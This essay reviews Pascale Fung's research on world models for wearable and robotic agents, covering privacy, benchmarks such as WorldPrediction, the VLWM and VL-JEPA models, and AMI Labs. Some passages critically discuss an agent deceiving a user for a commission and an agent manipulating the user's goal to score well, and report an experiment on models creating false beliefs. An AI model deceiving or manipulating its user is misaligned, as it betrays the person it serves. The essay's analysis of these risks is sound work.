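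Such a memory has to store less and less about each new day. This works well when the days are alike, because the agent can record the hundredth breakfast as "same as usual". But if the agent merges similar mornings, it loses details such as whether the user took her pill today. If she asks and the agent answers from her usual routine, it has hallucinated a memory.

For many purposes, an external store seems more practical than Fung and colleagues suggest. A year of the video above would take 2.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Finding the right ten seconds in that video is harder than storing it. The theft of a searchable record of a year of someone's life would also do that person serious harm.

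### Protecting the recordings

Smart glasses can pick up private conversations, and a home robot can learn a household's routines. The simplest protection that Fung and colleagues propose is to encrypt personal data and the model's weights on the device, so that a thief can't read them. But if the data never leave the device, the model has to run there too. In Veerabadran and colleagues' open-ended test, models small enough to suit a wearable scored 21–25%, and the largest scored 49–55%.

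A company may also want to improve its central model using many people's data. In federated learning, each device keeps its recordings and sends only a gradient, which describes how the model should change. But a gradient can reveal the data used to calculate it. If a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, then with a standard training loss, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the matching input, and the gradient for b is the error alone. If a device sends 6 and 15 for the weights and 3 for b, anyone who sees them can divide 6 and 15 by 3 to recover the private inputs, 2 and 5. Large networks make this harder, but an attacker can search for inputs that would produce the same gradient.

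Differential privacy addresses the leak by adding random noise. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results R,

$$P[M(D) \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in R]$$

With ε = 0.1, including Ana's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the result reveals very little about her. The noise also hides useful patterns, and Fung and colleagues acknowledge that it may make the model less accurate. It would probably lower accuracy most for people with unusual needs, because only a few users' data show those needs.

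An agent can also leak information while doing its job. Data minimisation means using and sharing only what the task requires. An agent buying a metro ticket needs to know the destination, but shouldn't send the ticket company the wearer's calendar. Fung and colleagues note that web agents sometimes reveal sensitive information unnecessarily, and that researchers are still working on how to prevent this.

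All of this is meant to protect the user, but the glasses also record her friends and the strangers on her train. Veerabadran and colleagues blurred faces and kept other people out of the background, but a user can't do that on her commute.

### Whose goals the agent serves

Fung and colleagues also worry about anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a machine as if it were a person. Users may overestimate what an agent can do, believe its hallucinations, or let it influence their behaviour. They propose that developers be clear about the agent's abilities and limits. But in the same paper they count greater trust among the benefits of embodiment, and describe avatars that mirror a user's smile. It is unclear how much a disclaimer can do to counter anthropomorphism when an avatar behaves this way.

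A user model makes influence easier because it helps the agent predict which message will work. Fung and colleagues want agents to predict emotional reactions and plan their conversation strategically, to guide users towards the users' own goals. The same method can guide users towards other people's goals. If Ana wrongly believes that the last metro has left, an agent working for her would correct the mistake, but one that earns a commission on taxis could profit by keeping quiet. The two agents could have identical models of Ana and the metro, and differ only in the cost function they use for planning.

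Slater and colleagues' experiment suggests that models already have some of the necessary skill. GPT-5 succeeded on nearly 80% of the tasks that required creating false beliefs. All the models did better at creating true ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for alignment, but the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. The experiment tested what models could do when instructed, so it doesn't show how often they would choose to deceive anyone. Often a company will make that choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that a seller could detect loneliness and use it to promote products, or that an employer could look for signs that someone is about to resign.

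Encryption and differential privacy do little about this, because the agent is using data it is supposed to have. Data minimisation helps more, since an agent can't exploit data it never collected, but it conflicts most directly with usefulness. In the goal inference tests, adding a relevant source such as speech or phone data improved open-ended answers by up to 30%, and irrelevant sources barely hurt the large models' performance. A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore want to collect everything. Rules about whose interests an agent may serve seem at least as important as rules about data storage.

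### Helping with the wrong thing

The paper's ethics section says very little about agents that pursue the wrong goal, mentioning "human value alignment" only in a closing list of other challenges. Yet a user model creates new ways to get the goal wrong, because the agent acts on what it infers as well as on what the user asks for. Liu and colleagues imagine a care robot that infers that an elderly person wants to stand up. The robot moves to help, but the person only wanted to shift position, and falls. A better model of physics wouldn't have corrected the robot's mistake.

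An agent might also change the user's goal to match the outcome. If its cost function measures how closely events match Ana's wishes, the agent can score as well by persuading her to want a taxi as by finding her a metro.

Asking first would prevent many of these mistakes, and Fung and colleagues want agents to ask when they need clarification. But an agent with a bad user model may not detect that it needs clarification. The robot that ignored Ana's beliefs put the probability that she wanted a pen at 89%, so a rule to ask whenever confidence fell below 80% would not have stopped it. Handing someone an unwanted pen is harmless, but a robot should ask before lifting a person out of a chair, even if it is almost certain that the person wants to get up.

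## June 2025 to 2026: benchmarks, working models and the move to AMI Labs

In the 2025 paper, Fung and colleagues wanted world models to choose human-scale steps, which V-JEPA 2-AC could not do. Her group at FAIR had published a test of this ability earlier in June 2025, and later that year it published two models designed to do parts of it. Delong Chen was joint first author of all three papers, and Fung was last author.

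### Which action explains the change?

*WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung et al., 2025) is a benchmark with two tasks, built from videos of people cooking, repairing things and assembling furniture. In the easier task, a model sees two photographs and has to pick which of four video clips shows what happened between them. For example, if a remote control is closed in the first photograph and open with an empty battery compartment in the second, the right clip shows someone taking the batteries out. In the harder task, the photographs are taken further apart, and the model has to pick the real order of three to ten clips from four options. Random guessing scores 25% on either task.

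If the correct clip came from the same video as the photographs, a model could find it by matching background details such as the tablecloth. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with an "action equivalent", a clip of the same action filmed somewhere else or from a very different angle. They also take the wrong options from that other footage, so the background no longer reveals the answer.

Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the best VLM tested, picked the right action 57.0% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best ordering score, 38.1%, working from another model's written descriptions of the clips. Video generators were much worse at picking actions. CogVideoX scored 30.1% when it made a video of each candidate action and the researchers chose the one whose last frame was closest to the second photograph. That result fits Fung's doubts about predicting pixels, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge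 that comparing last frames is a poor way to choose.

People scored 100% only because the researchers tested each candidate item on two people and kept only those that both got right. This is a sensible way to remove items with no visible answer, but a third person would probably miss a few of the remaining items.

The low ordering scores may be due more to poor visual recognition than to poor planning. Small planners that Chen and colleagues trained for the ordering task scored 34–37%, but as much as 70.6% when given human-written descriptions of the clips. A VLM that fails this test might therefore know that you drain pasta after boiling it, but not recognise the draining. Both tasks also show the final state, so a model explains a change that has already happened, whereas an agent deciding what to do has to predict the result without seeing it.

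The models in these tests all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a baseline and don't measure what late-2026 models can do.

FAIR released two other tests of physical understanding in the same month. IntPhys 2 uses simulated videos to test whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing while it is out of sight. In Minimal Video Pairs, a model answers the same question about two nearly identical videos with opposite answers, and gets credit only if it is right about both.

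### VLWM: planning in words

In September 2025, the group published a high-level planner called the Vision Language World Model, or VLWM. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, describe how it works:

1. A program divides each training video into nested segments, from the whole video down to moments a few seconds long, and a small VLM writes a caption for each. For one collection of first-person video, this turned 1.1 terabytes into less than 900 megabytes.
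2. A large language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads the captions and writes down the goal, the starting and finishing states, and a list of actions, each followed by the change it causes. It criticises and rewrites its draft twice.
3. VLWM, which starts out as an ordinary VLM with 8 billion parameters, learns to predict this text from video frames.
4. Given a new scene and a goal, VLWM writes several candidate plans, including the change it expects after each action. For "preheat the skillet", it might write that the skillet goes from cold to hot.
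5. A critic, which is a smaller language model, gives each plan a cost, and the planner picks the cheapest.

VLWM can also skip the search and write a single plan straight through. Chen and colleagues call this "system 1" and the search "system 2", after psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. System 1 is quicker, but the model can't undo a bad step.

The critic learns without human ratings of VLWM's plans. The researchers take part of a plan, such as "fill the kettle, boil the water", and teach the critic that adding the real next step should lower the cost. Adding a step from an unrelated task, such as sanding a table leg, should raise it, and so should shuffling the steps. For each pair of plans, the training penalty is

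$$\max(0,\; 1 + C_{\text{better}} - C_{\text{worse}})^2$$

plus a small term that stops the costs from drifting. If the better plan costs 0.3 and the worse one 0.9, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. It falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of this expression, apparently by mistake, since that would reward the wrong order.)

The critic learns whether steps are relevant and in a sensible order, but not whether they are safe. "Lift the hot pan by its rim" is relevant to cooking and may come at the right point in the recipe. Chen and colleagues say developers could add penalties for breaking safety rules, but the paper's benchmarks measure only plan quality.

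Describing the state changes seems to help. In one test, the critic had to identify the point at which a plan reached its goal, before irrelevant steps began. Removing the descriptions lowered its accuracy from 96.9% to 88.1%, and from 90.1% to 64.0% on first-person kitchen videos, which were not in its training data. However, Llama wrote those descriptions with access to captions of what actually happened. VLWM has to predict the changes, and its predictions may be less useful.

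### How good are the plans?

The usual test for such planners is Visual Planning for Assistance (VPA), in which a model receives the video so far and the goal, and must predict the next three or four steps. The table gives the share of plans that were entirely correct. VidAssist, the best earlier system, uses a language model with 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset and number of steps | VLWM | VidAssist |
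|---|---|---|
| COIN, three steps | 27.9% | 21.8% |
| COIN, four steps | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| CrossTask, three steps | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| CrossTask, four steps | 7.2% | 7.4% |

VPA marks a plan wrong if it differs at all from what the person in the video did, even if it would have worked just as well. A score of 7% may therefore understate how often a cooking assistant's plans would work.

Chen and colleagues therefore also had five annotators compare pairs of plans, 550 times in total, without knowing where the plans came from. They turned the results of this test, called PlannerArena, into Elo ratings, a system from chess that here starts at 1000. VLWM with search came first at 1261, followed by Llama 4 Maverick at 1099. The datasets' own reference plans got only 952, behind every model except the weakest. A low VPA score thus partly reflects the poor quality of the plans that VPA treats as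 correct.

According to the abstract, search improved VLWM's Elo score by 27% over system 1 (1261 against 992). The results table labels the 992 entry "System-1", with an asterisk, but the text and the table's caption describe it as a version that deliberately picks the plan with the highest cost. If the text is right, the 27% compares the plans that the critic rated best and worst, and the advantage of searching over writing one plan is probably smaller.

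The percentage doesn't mean much, because Elo's starting point is arbitrary. If everyone had started at 2000, the same gap would have been an improvement of 13.5%. A gap of 269 points implies winning about 82% of the time, which is more informative. But even that figure is rough, because with six entries and 550 comparisons, each pair met only about 37 times. The annotators also judged the plans by reading them, and a plan can read well while leaving out something you would notice only when carrying it out.

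The group also reports a new best score of 45.4% on WorldPrediction's ordering task, obtained without using VLWM itself. Another model described the photographs and clips in words, and the critic picked the ordering with the lowest cost. The wrong options in that task are shuffled sequences, and the critic was trained to tell shuffled sequences from real ones. The score is therefore good evidence that the critic can apply this skill to unfamiliar descriptions, but much weaker evidence that either model is simulating the world.

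VLWM also fits poorly with the case against generative models. Chen and colleagues call it a "JEPA-style" model because it predicts a summary of the future instead of pixels, but it learns by predicting the next word. It began as a generative VLM, learned from text that a generative model wrote, and uses an adapted Llama as its critic. Its results support predicting consequences and comparing several plans, which a language model can do.

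### VL-JEPA: predicting meanings instead of words

The group tested the objection to next-word prediction more directly with its next model. *VL-JEPA*, by Chen, Shukor and colleagues including LeCun (2025), describes a model that takes a video and a question and predicts the embedding of the answer. A separate decoder turns the embedding into words only when someone needs to read the answer.

A person might answer "the lamp is turned off" or "room will go dark" when asked what will happen if you flip a light switch down. For a model that predicts words, these are two different targets because they have no words in common. VL-JEPA predicts embeddings, and the embeddings of the two answers can be close together, so it has roughly one target.

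If training rewarded only closeness, the model could give every sentence the same embedding and be right every time. The researchers prevent this by also training the model to push the embeddings of different examples apart.

Chen and colleagues compared this approach with an ordinary VLM, using the same frozen vision encoder, video data, batch size and number of training steps. VL-JEPA had about half as many trainable parameters. After 500,000 examples, the two models performed about equally. After 15 million, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 and the VLM 7.1 on CIDEr, which measures how much a model's captions overlap with human-written ones. In video classification, the right label was among VL-JEPA's top five predictions 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the VLM.

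This is the best evidence in the group's work that predicting embeddings is more efficient, because most other factors were held equal. One difference was that VL-JEPA's targets came from an existing text encoder, which already captured which sentences have similar meanings. The training was also short. The full VL-JEPA was trained on more than 3 billion examples, about 200 times as many, and the VLM might have narrowed the gap with that much data. VL-JEPA's captioning score in this comparison had barely changed after the first 5 million examples.

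The full model has 1.6 billion parameters and scored 65.7% on WorldPrediction's easier task, compared with 57.0% for a VLM about 45 times its size. It makes one embedding from the two photographs and picks the clip whose embedding is nearest. Forecasting is closer to what an agent needs to do, because the model isn't given the outcome. After further training on kitchen videos, the model included the correct action 10 seconds ahead in its top five predictions 11.7% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the largest V-JEPA 2 model. V-JEPA 2 was better at one second ahead, by 39.7% to 34.2%.

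The model's main attraction for smart glasses may be that it can process video continuously and produce words only when something changes. On recordings of skilled activities, some of them first-person, decoding at selected moments about every 2.85 seconds gave descriptions as good as decoding every second. However, the program selected those moments by dividing up the finished recording, while glasses would have to detect changes without access to later footage.

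VL-JEPA's hallucination results are surprisingly ordinary, given how Fung came to world models. On two tests of whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture, it scored 85.7% and 86.3%. SmolVLM-2B, a generative model of similar size, scored 87.5% and 88.8%, and Qwen2-VL-2B scored 91.3% on the newer test. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting embeddings makes hallucination worse, but it does suggest that a model can hallucinate objects even when it doesn't generate words.

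Chen and colleagues say they are not proposing a universal alternative to VLMs, because that would require testing on reasoning, tool use and agentic tasks, "where current token generative VLMs excel". Much of what an agent does when it buys a metro ticket on someone's phone falls into these categories.

### The move to AMI Labs

The VL-JEPA paper still lists Fung at FAIR. LeCun launched AMI Labs in March 2026 and raised roughly $1 billion (Goldman, 2026, *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*). By 19 May, Fung was on the programme of an Italian conference as a speaker from AMI Labs (AI Week, 2026, *Towards AI that understands the Real World*). Her title at the company is Chief Research & Innovation Officer.

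The company's aims closely match those of the 2025 paper. AMI Labs says it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". Its agents would use world models to predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". The uses it names include industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. The difficulties with penalties and safety filters apply to these aims as much as to the earlier proposal.

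Fung set out her own view in an invited talk at ICML on 7 July 2026. In her abstract on ICML's website, *Towards AI Agents In the Real World*, she says that imitation and reinforcement learning have produced agents that are strong online but limited in physical settings. Her solution is still to model both the physical world and the user's mind.

Leiphone's edited translation of the talk describes two sorts of agent. One runs on a wearable device and guides its user through a task. Fung wants it to have episodic memory so that it doesn't, for example, explain a station's ticket machine to someone who has used it before. In an unfamiliar place, the agent should offer help unprompted, which means working out whether the user is standing at a coffee machine to make a cappuccino or sitting in a restaurant waiting to order. This is harder than the goal inference test at Meta, where the wearer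 had already asked for help.

The other kind of agent controls a car, a drone or a robot. It has to plan at every level, from "clean my room" down to tiny motor movements, while remembering what it has already done. VLWM plans at the highest level and V-JEPA 2-AC at the lowest. Joining them is a separate problem because VLWM writes its steps as sentences, while V-JEPA 2-AC needs a photograph of each goal.

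Fung argues that language models learn about the world second-hand. She also says they need trillions of tokens and still learn physics much more slowly than people do. That last point is true, but V-JEPA 2 is also slow by human standards. It was trained on a million hours of video, which would take a person about 114 years to watch without sleeping.

### The benchmark figures in the talk

Fung supported her case with five benchmarks, for which Leiphone gives these scores:

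| Benchmark | What it tests | People | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPhy | Physical reasoning and action in simulations | 64.7% | 41.2% (a Claude model) |
| IntPhys 2 | Spotting impossible events | Nearly perfect | 55.6% at most |
| PhysBench | Questions about objects and how they behave | 95.9% | Under 52% |
| PAI-Bench | Questions about robot, driving and other videos | 93.2% | About 65% |
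| WorldPrediction | Choosing and ordering actions | Nearly perfect | 50% at most |

The last figure is too low even for the older models. Fung's own paper reports 57.0% for a VLM on the easier task, and all the models score below 50% only on the ordering task. The human scores should also be read with some care, because people fail more than a third of DeepPhy and WorldPrediction's human score is perfect by design.

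The age of the models is a bigger problem. The DeepPhy comparison includes GPT-4o, which OpenAI released more than two years before the talk. GPT-4o often failed tests of tracking people's beliefs on which GPT-5 did very well, so physical understanding may have improved too. The table supports a claim about the models tested, but Fung concludes from it that language models and VLMs in general can learn the physics textbook without really understanding the physical world.

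Low scores for VLMs also don't show that a JEPA would do better. Fung says JEPA models beat the general-purpose models on IntPhys 2 but remain behind people. Separating the effect of a model's design from the effects of its age, size and training data would require training both kinds of model on the same video and giving them the same physics tests. The matched experiment with VL-JEPA made this kind of comparison for captions and labels, which are very different from predicting physical events such as a pan tipping over.
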